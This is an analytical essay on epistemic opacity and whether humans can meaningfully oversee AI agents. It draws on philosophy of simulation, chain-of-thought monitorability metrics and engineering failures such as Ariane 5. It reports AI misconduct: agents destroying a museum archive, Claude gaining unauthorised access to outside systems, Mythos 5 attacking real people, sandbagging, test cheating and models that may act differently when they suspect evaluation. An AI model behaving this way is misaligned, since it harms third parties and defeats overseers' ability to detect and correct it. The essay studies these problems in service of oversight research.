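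A curator who understood the museum's loss could work out what would have happened if the agents had run in a different order. If the second agent had shrunk the catalogue before the first agent looked for duplicates, the copies would no longer have matched. As long as the first agent's search compared files exactly, it would have found nothing to delete, and the full-size archive would have survived. The order of the work therefore matters, and either agent might be harmless without the other. An overseer needs to make such inferences to judge whether the agents can safely run again and to choose a change that will prevent another loss.

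Someone can know an explanation of a climate model's result and still be far from having these abilities. Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which projected that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Explaining that figure through the computer's electronics or the individual calculations would be hopeless, because both are too intricate. But people can explain it in terms of the modelled climate. The model began in a certain state, its equations describe how such states change, and tests give reason to think that the program solves the equations well enough. Beisbart considers this explanation fairly easy to know, but it does not enable anyone to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres.

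Beisbart therefore defines opacity by how difficult it is to know and understand why an outcome arose. He measures this difficulty for average scientists who have set up the method and just applied it for the first time. On this definition, opacity comes in degrees and people can sometimes overcome it. A program that is opaque in one application can also be clear in another, for instance when the starting state has a solution that people can write as a formula.

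Scientists can answer questions about nearby cases by rerunning the simulation with one thing changed, as climate scientists routinely do. Beisbart accepts that reruns help but points out that they are slow. In one study he cites, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate a month. At that rate, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days, for each question. Scientists may also develop a feel for a model after many runs, but they can usually predict only the direction of a change, such as more rain, and not the amount.

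The objection is stronger for agents, because restoring a copy of the museum's server, editing one message and restarting the agents would take little computation compared with rerunning a climate model. But a language model's output usually depends partly on chance, so the museum would need several reruns to be confident that the edit caused a difference. Reruns are also impossible when an agent has done something that nobody can undo, such as sending an email that a customer has already read. And the person in charge still has to think of the right question, since nobody at the museum would have tried reversing the order of the agents without first suspecting that the order mattered.

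### Whether better design would remove the opacity

Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that large programs are opaque because their developers failed to divide them into manageable parts, not because human minds are limited. He agrees that nobody can follow every path through a large program, but thinks nobody needs to if the program is well designed. Clear boundaries between parts let people find a mistake in one part and correct it there.

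Suppose that 1,000 steps fall into 20 groups of 50, and that the groups affect one another only through a short statement of what each has done. There are then 24,500 pairs of steps within the groups and 190 pairs of groups, a total of about a twentieth of the 499,500 pairs among all 1,000 steps. Dividing the groups further would reduce the number again.

Newman also cites a study by Li and colleagues (2011) of a large software system over several releases. Defects that spanned more than one component took over twenty times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. This is good evidence that the way developers divide a system affects how well they can repair it. The defects that were more likely to persist are also the ones that resemble the museum's failures.

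A historical case also supports Newman. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recalls how Prony organised the calculation of large mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each human computer had to understand only her own step, but a leading mathematician could survey the whole process and in principle check every part of it. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. Evidently, a process with a huge number of steps need not be opaque if they all follow a plan somebody worked out in advance. Agents often have to make up the plan as they go, and then nobody fills the mathematician's role.

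Durán and Formanek reply to Newman that good engineering itself creates some opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the inner details of one part from people who work on another, so that they can ignore what doesn't concern them. This makes large programs manageable, but it depends on judging correctly which details other people can ignore. At the museum, the second agent lacked a fact that was a detail of the first agent's job.

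Even a clean division into parts may not last. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022), Lenhard argues that the parts of complex simulations tend to lose their independence for reasons inherent in the method, and names three techniques that cause this. Parameterization substitutes a simplified description for a process too small or complex to represent directly. Tuning adjusts values until the simulation as a whole behaves properly. Kludging adds makeshift, poorly understood code to solve an immediate problem.

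Suppose a faulty cloud module makes a climate model too warm, and the modellers tune a value in the ocean module to compensate. The overall temperature now fits the observations, although neither module is right. If the modellers later correct the cloud module, the fit gets worse, and someone who examined the ocean module alone would find a value that made no sense. Lenhard thinks such techniques are to some extent inevitable in complex models, so testing the behaviour of the whole becomes more important.

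Although they disagree, Newman and Lenhard both think that makeshift programming damages the boundaries between parts. Newman describes it as a debt that developers take on when they cut corners, while Lenhard doubts that they can avoid it altogether. Which argument fits an agent will depend a good deal on how developers build it. Newman's fits a hand-written program with separate calls and narrow tasks. Training an agent on the results of whole tasks is more like tuning, because it rewards any combination of behaviors that produces a good score, including behaviors that compensate for one another. The comparison with tuning is only an analogy, and Lenhard's evidence comes from simulations.

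In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that philosophers have focused too much on whether a process is opaque and too little on how opaque it is. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and it can become less opaque to the same person over time. If the opacity is essential, the person's capacities limit how far it can fall. Scientists may still be able to make a very opaque process less opaque, even if they never make it fully transparent.

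Greif also makes essential opacity less absolute. In his view, opacity is essential exactly to the extent that a person has no realistic way to get past the constraints of the situation. If so, a new tool could eventually remove opacity that was once essential. Whether an agent's opacity counts as "essential" then matters less to an overseer than whether anyone can reduce it enough before a decision is due.

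People can sometimes reduce it by looking for higher-level regularities instead of following the individual steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a model by Thomas Schelling in which squares of two colours on a chessboard have preferences about the colours of their neighbours. Schelling found that both strong and mild preferences produced fully segregated boards. A person who knows this can predict, without following any moves, that weakening a strong preference to a mild one won't prevent segregation. This prediction is the kind of inference to a nearby case that Hills requires. The Game of Life rows show no equally simple pattern, and a group of agents may not have one either.

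### Applying the accounts to agents

These philosophers developed their accounts for simulations, software and scientific methods. The right-hand column of the table applies those accounts to agents with readable steps, which goes beyond what the philosophers claim.

| Account | Where the opacity comes from | What it would mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | A person does not know all the relevant elements | The run is opaque to a supervisor who reads only the entries that a monitor flags |
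| Durán and Formanek | A person cannot access and check every step of the justification | The trace provides access, but may be too long to check |
| Imbert | Nobody can inspect the whole, though single parts may be clear | Every message makes sense and the run as a whole does not |
| Beisbart | It is hard to know and understand why the outcome arose | A reviewer has approved every entry but cannot say what a changed entry would have done |
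| Newman | Developers divided the system badly | Clear boundaries and a record of shared files would make the agents easier to oversee |
| Lenhard | Tuning and makeshift repairs tie the parts together | After training on whole tasks, the parts may be hard to judge separately |
| San Pedro | It varies with the process and with what the person knows | The programmer of the scaffold may understand a trace that baffles the curator |

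Beisbart's account sets the most demanding standard here and comes closest to what oversight needs. Meaningful oversight includes understanding a problem well enough to judge it, and an overseer who cannot reason about nearby cases will find it hard to tell a harmless oddity from a warning sign. But an overseer rarely needs to understand everything about a run. The curator has to know why the photographs disappeared, but doesn't need to understand the thousands of other steps that had no bearing on them. Beisbart's definition allows for this, since it concerns the reasons for a particular outcome. However, nobody knows which steps had a bearing until somebody has traced the connections.

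Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to language models. He describes a process as opaque when the people responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in a timely manner. Opacity therefore depends partly on how much time they have. A trace that takes a week to read is opaque to an operator who has an hour, even if an investigator could understand it later. Schliesser observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards.

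Schliesser is particularly concerned about learning from failure. After an aircraft accident, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. When a language model has contributed to an accident, they can establish what its output did, but may not be able to tell which instructions or internal states led to it. He writes that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder.

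That is a fair description of the calculations inside a model, but it seems too strong for an agent whose scaffold stores messages, tool calls and results. A commenter on the essay gave a modest counterexample. A language model was screening stories and approved some that implied attraction between the characters. Its chain of thought showed that it had interpreted the stories correctly and approved them because the instructions mentioned only explicit sex. The commenter could see at once how to reword the instructions. But the whole explanation lay in one decision and one instruction. The record would have been less helpful if the cause had been a combination of distant steps.

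Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, pointed out that people face much the same opacity when they rely on human experts. Schliesser agrees, and thinks language models intensify an old problem of government and administration. Organisations have long used records, audits and courts to cope with processes that no single person can follow. He expects them to add language models to these procedures, replacing steps that people could survey. He also warns that the skills needed to maintain such processes and deal with their failures may become scarce. If San Pedro is right that opacity depends on what the reader knows, losing these skills would make traces more opaque even if the agents stayed the same.

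## The case that oversight does not need understanding of the whole

Some people think overseers can treat AI agents much as people treat weather forecasts. Most people who rely on a forecast couldn't explain how forecasters arrived at it, and the forecasters can't follow every calculation behind it either, but people use forecasts because they have usually been good enough. On this view, the museum's curator needs good evidence that the two agents rarely do damage, or a dependable alarm for when they do, but doesn't have to understand how the agents' work fits together.

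### Trusting a process that nobody can survey

Durán and Formanek made a version of this argument for computer simulations. They call a process opaque when a person cannot access and survey its steps. Their argument builds on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but only a reliable one makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

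Their own theory, computational reliabilism, applies this to simulations. Suppose a simulation predicts that the Arctic will warm, and a scientist believes it for that reason. If the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, the scientist's belief is justified, even though the scientist never followed the calculation and the simulation may sometimes be wrong.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know why the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a test must be able to give reasons for trusting it. Without this requirement, the theory could not explain why scientists put so much work into testing. For example, a simulation of segregation may begin by placing households at random. If its random-number generator is faulty, researchers can't trust the results, however well the rest of the program works. Trust therefore depends on a chain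 of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

They name four sources of evidence for reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the mathematical model correctly, and validation checks that the model matches the world closely enough for its intended use. A developer whose program calculates the path of a thrown ball could verify it against the textbook formula and validate it by filming real throws.

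Robustness analysis looks for results on which different models agree. In an example from Durán and Formanek, Ajelli and colleagues (2010) ran two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The first represented individual people and their contacts in detail. The second divided the population into map cells connected by travel and treated the people within each cell as mixing evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. Since the models were so different, their agreement suggests that the timing did not result from the particular assumptions of either one.

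A history of successes and failures also counts as evidence. Engineers simulating a network can look at earlier projects to see whether a ring or a star layout worked for similar purposes. Finally, experts judge whether the assumptions are sound and whether a result falls within a plausible range. Ajelli's team, for instance, expected the gap of 5 to 10 per cent because they knew how assuming even mixing would affect the results. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak on its own but give it more weight in climate science, where scarce data make validation difficult.

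An organisation could collect all four kinds of evidence about its agents by testing them on tasks with known answers, comparing different models on the same job, recording failures and asking specialists to examine samples. If the museum had run both agents on a copy of its server and counted the full-size photographs before and after, it would have discovered the loss without anyone reading a step. But Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds, so an overseer still has to judge when the evidence is sufficient.

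### Relying on what other people know

People also depend on one another for knowledge they could not obtain themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig considers a layperson who has no evidence for a claim, could not gather any, and might not understand it if an expert explained it. He argues that this person can still rationally believe the claim if there are good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it. Hardwig himself believes relativity physics is correct, although he cannot follow the mathematics. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which seems absurd.

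Hardwig goes further and argues that thinking for oneself can be the less rational choice. A patient who self-diagnoses after reading a little about an illness will probably do worse than one who trusts a competent doctor. The same could be true of a curator who overrules a well-tested monitor after skimming a few pages of a trace.

Experts depend on other experts too. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, draws on Hardwig's 1991 work to explain that gathering and analysing evidence often takes too much time or money for any single scientist. Suppose one physicist builds a detector, another writes the software that analyses its data and a third works out the theory. None of them could justify the published result alone. Hardwig's work allows two descriptions of this case. Either the group knows the result and no member does, or each member knows it by trusting the others, without the full justification.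 On both descriptions, science accepts results that no single person can fully justify.

This is a good reason not to require one overseer to understand everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition doesn't require that either, since it requires a person who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. But Hardwig also holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Learning that an expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. In the physics team, each part of the evidence has been examined by someone. At the museum, nobody had examined what the agents' jobs did in combination, so the curator had no expert to trust.

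A reliabilist can reply that the chain may end with an engineer who has tested the system many times, because those tests give the engineer evidence of its reliability even without an understanding of each run. That seems right as long as the tests cover the agents working together.

### Looking for specified kinds of misbehaviour

AI developers use a more modest version of this view, in which an overseer need only be able to detect certain kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

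A monitor can follow a model's work even if the model's chain of thought is incomplete. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does long multiplication without ever writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the multiplication. They therefore care about faithfulness only insofar as it affects monitoring.

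OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. A process evaluation uses problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of the OpenAI evaluations to 12 models, did this with physics questions whose solutions depend on known theorems. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict a feature of the result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

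The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of all other runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 coding tasks and cheats on 50 of them.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor clears the run |
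|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated (50 runs) | 40 | 10 |
| Agent did not cheat (950 runs) | 95 | 855 |

The true positive rate is 40/50, or 0.8, and the true negative rate is 855/950, or 0.9, so g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 95 per cent of these runs, against 89.5 per cent for the monitor in the table, but its g-mean² would be zero because its true positive rate would be zero. A monitor that flagged everything would also score zero, and one that flagged runs by coin toss would score about 0.25.

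Intervention evaluations need to account for the possibility that a model might have behaved the same way without the change. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The hint raised the rate by 0.6, so it accounts for roughly 18 of the 24 answers, but nobody can observe which 18. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the score comes from observed outcomes, while the intervention's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Beisbart's super-scientist could not answer this kind of question either. We can use repeated runs to estimate the average effect, but not to determine whether the intervention changed the outcome of a particular run.

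OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Giving monitors more time to reason also helped more when they had the chain of thought. On this view, readable steps are still useful, but nobody has to assemble them into an understanding of the whole.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". In preliminary work, asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, improved detection further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. Monitorability also varied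 by type of misbehaviour and was very low in one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user too much.

Even a monitor with a good score can leave people with many cases to judge. Suppose the monitor in the table watches a million runs, 100 of which involve cheating. It would catch about 80 of those and wrongly flag nearly 100,000 others, so only about one flag in 1,250 would be correct. A second check could sort the flags, but somebody or something still has to understand each flagged case well enough to judge it. The monitor helps mostly with noticing, and less with the other three abilities in meaningful oversight.

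### Whether past reliability carries over

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs without causing harm. If it caused harm in one run in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 runs would be only about 5 per cent, so an overseer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. If the developer retrains the model, or the museum puts the agent in charge of its payroll, the 3,000 runs provide much weaker evidence.

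Simulations change during development too, but Durán and Formanek expect a simulation model to stabilise eventually. They also warn that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another. Developers often retrain AI agents, and one reason to have a general-purpose agent is to give it new tasks.

Developers can respond by measuring monitorability again after every change. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI will report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models and has added results for several earlier ones. Repeated measurement can detect gradual changes, such as the weakening that Taylor and colleagues report in many of the properties that make models monitorable. Earlier models can also provide some evidence about later ones. OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability in two large reinforcement learning runs, though it cautions that much larger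 runs might have a different effect.

Measurements can also mislead. During one training run, OpenAI's score for detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) appeared to fall. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the metric was counting ordinary wrong answers as misbehaviour that the monitor had missed. They now use 60 per cent of the samples for each problem to decide whether an intervention had a real effect, and the other 40 per cent to calculate the score. With this method, the later part of the run has too few valid cases to report. This example illustrates why Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the test.

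Retesting deals well with retraining but only partly with new tasks, because developers can't test an agent on work that nobody has thought of yet. An organisation can limit its agents to tested tasks, but it then loses some of the flexibility that made them attractive.

### Failures that nobody was looking for

A monitor can miss kinds of failure that its designers did not anticipate. OpenAI acknowledges that each of its evaluations covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning and that many other properties remain untested.

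*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an example. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it.

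Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A reliabilist can fairly cite this as a process that improved after a failure, and finding those four again is some evidence that the new search works.

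However, the wider search still began with signs of internet access, so it would not have flagged the museum's agents for deleting and shrinking files on a local server, which they had permission to do. A reliabilist could respond by checking results as well as conduct. A program that counted the full-size copies would have caught the loss whatever its cause, but only if somebody had decided beforehand that those copies mattered. Deciding what to check is easy for a museum with one photo server but much harder for an organisation with thousands of things that agents must not damage.

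### Tests that the model recognises

Evidence about reliability is also weaker if a system behaves differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

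This figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, but it matters because suspicion could hide misbehaviour from the tests. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be under test, and otherwise misbehaves in one test in ten. If it never suspected a test, it would have about one chance in 38,000 of passing 100 tests without misbehaving. If it suspected 96 of them, it could misbehave only in the other four, and would have about a 66 per cent chance of passing all 100.

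Anthropic's own audits also found signs that the model's suspicion of being tested affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts received a score meaning that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32 to 36 per cent. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

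A reliabilist's best reply is to appeal to what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If researchers could establish this, the 96 per cent would matter much less. But they would need to compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves in tests or real work when it does not, and they have few unsuspecting cases if it suspects nearly every test.

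Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A failed test can therefore be strong evidence against a model, and stronger than a pass would be in its favour.

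### What an outside reviewer accepted

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies largely on evidence of this kind to argue that severe hidden misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training and an assessment of the models' alignment. Anthropic also lists limitations, including the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

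METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

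A reliabilist can accept all of this. Evidence of reliability need not rule out every hidden fault to support a decision about particular models at a particular time, and METR's reasoning suggests reconsidering that decision when the models become more capable. But evidence that the models have limited capabilities gives little reason to trust the oversight process itself.

METR's review is also an example of the layered trust that Hardwig describes, in which a layperson relies on one expert to assess another. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.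 An outsider who trusted only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. More access for reviewers would help, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

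## Do checked parts make a checked system?

One part of a system is usually easier to test or review than the whole, so overseers would like to check the parts and conclude that the system is sound. The three positions disagree about how often this works, and the answer depends on what the overseers are checking for.

A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever every part has it and the connections between parts meet stated conditions. Being free of lead is compositional, because a toy contains no lead if none of its parts do and the assembler adds nothing else. Fitting through a door is not compositional, because every board of a wardrobe may fit through a door that the assembled wardrobe does not.

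A property of the parts often doesn't hold for the whole system because it depends on something outside the part. The museum's first deletion, for instance, was harmless only while the catalogue kept its full-size copies. Small deviations can also add up. Each new price for the book about flies was within 30 per cent of the price it was based on, yet the book ended up costing more than 23 million dollars.

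### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is valid if every step is valid. Each step must follow from the assumptions or from earlier steps by a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. So if the assumptions are true, every step is true, including the conclusion, however long the proof is. A later step also can't make an earlier one false, whereas shrinking the catalogue made an earlier deletion harmful.

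A computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for short periods, so their focusing is typically much weaker than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved it only in two dimensions. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the models produced the proof on 18 October and OpenAI completed a Lean version the next day. OpenAI has published both.

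Nobody has to check the argument by hand, but a person still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions of its terms. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, the kernel guarantees only that the proof proves the statement written in Lean. If that statement mistranslates the conjecture in the paper's title, Lean gives no error message. For example, if a Lean file defined "wave" so narrowly that only a completely flat surface counted, every step could be valid and the theorem true, but the theorem would not apply to waves that focus.

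This reading takes time and expertise. When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A certificate may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December OpenAI posted six papers about spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, the structure that calculus relies on. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, but the papers also claim there are infinitely many.

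People can take responsibility for a result even if they didn't devise the argument, provided the proof has been checked and the statement is correct. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of proofs that it helped to formalise in Lean, although AI generated the mathematical arguments.

### Knowing that a result is right and knowing why

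The Jacobian conjecture was a claim about parts and wholes. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) describes it as the claim that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable.

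The counterexample is quick to check. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which makes the map reversible near every point. But anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output which of the three went in. A Lean verification appeared on the day of the announcement, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check in another proof-checking system.

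None of this explains why such a map exists. For the determinant to be constant, well over a thousand coefficients have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients that can be adjusted in the map. Terence Tao writes that the construction, presented this way, appears "like a massive miracle". The day after the announcement, he posted an explanation meant to make it look less miraculous.

Tao starts with a map that multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors. Any one can serve as the linear expression, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic expressions have no root in common, a small change to the input can't turn one of these choices into another, so the map is still reversible near that input. Tao then restricts the map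 to a three-dimensional slice. There are three kinds of slice, and the construction works for only one. Tao can confirm this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Someone who follows this explanation can answer questions about nearby cases, as Hills's account of understanding requires. They can say why three inputs collide rather than two, and work out that multiplying a linear expression by a cubic one would make four collide. Someone who has only checked the determinant and the three points can't answer these questions.

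Explanations don't always come so quickly. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's papers has a long stretch of routine preparation and then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text without emphasis. The result has a Lean proof, but Yuen writes that this "doesn't give me any understanding".

A mathematician can use a theorem without an explanation of why it is true, because the theorem covers every case in its statement. Someone overseeing an AI agent usually has only the record of one run, which doesn't cover other cases the way a theorem would.

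### Parts that met their specifications

Engineers routinely build systems from parts that have passed their own tests. The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

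The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold whole numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 had a considerably higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number was too large to fit. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The back-up unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running because on earlier rockets it had allowed controllers to resume an interrupted countdown quickly.

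Engineers had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what they expected Ariane 5 to need. They had also found seven variables whose conversion could cause an error. They protected four and left the other three, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But nobody tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of its specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that tests of the unit on its own, or its use on Ariane 4, had validated it. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

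NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it descended. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names premature engine shutdown as the probable cause. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the movement could make a sensor give a false signal for a few hundredths of a second. The software read the sensors every hundredth of a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. At 40 metres, the software checked for stuck sensors and began to act on touchdown signals. The false signal had stopped by then, so the sensor passed the check. But the recorded touchdown was still in memory, so the software would have shut down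 the engines immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The individual design choices were sensible. Reading the sensors early kept the load on the processor constant, since changes in load had been a problem on other missions, and the check for stuck sensors worked when engineers tested it. The software had passed its reviews and tests. However, the JPL Special Review Board found that the system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. The software requirements left this out, so nobody tested for it.

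The team had several chances to notice. A leg test on 16 June 1997 hinted at the false signals, but a code review two weeks later didn't consider them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. A test of the legs with the flight software in June 1998 could not reveal the problem because a wiring diagram was wrong. The team corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again. Before the landing, more than 50 senior experts listed possible failures, including a false touchdown signal, but they had no concerns after the manufacturer described the software and its tests. An engineer finally found the fault by accident while testing the next lander, and one extra line of code corrected it. The engineer had pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, let go, and been surprised when the engines shut down.

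Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calls such cases component interaction accidents. Each component meets its requirements, but the way the components interact causes harm. A spare part does not protect against this, as Ariane's back-up unit showed. Leveson found that several spacecraft accidents with very different technical causes had strikingly similar systemic factors, meaning the reasons people made the errors.

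We can't infer from these cases how often sound parts make a faulty whole, because investigators write reports about failures rather than successful flights. The Inquiry Board notes that reviews in a programme of this size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures. The two faults were also easy to understand once someone looked at the right combination of parts, so they show contingent opacity at most.

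### Proofs that left out the surroundings

Formal proofs of each part of a system can miss flaws in how the parts work together. WPA2 is a protocol that protects Wi-Fi connections. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange messages, called a handshake, to work out a shared encryption key. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches of the core of this handshake, and the encryption method also had a security proof. But in 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to break WPA2 without guessing the password.

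*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains that WPA2's encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Installing a key again resets the counter, so the device can repeat values it has already used with that key. The handshake proofs covered whether the key stayed secret but did not model its installation. The proofs about the handshake and the proofs about the encryption could therefore both be correct while the connection was insecure.

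Later attacks got around the first repairs. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks and proved that certain repairs prevent them. They thought WPA2's mechanisms interact so subtly that there was "little hope for modular reasoning", so they modelled the mechanisms together. This partly supports the optimists, because people did verify a complicated protocol whose standard runs to more than 3,000 pages. But they had to analyse how the parts interact and could not rely on the earlier proofs of each part.

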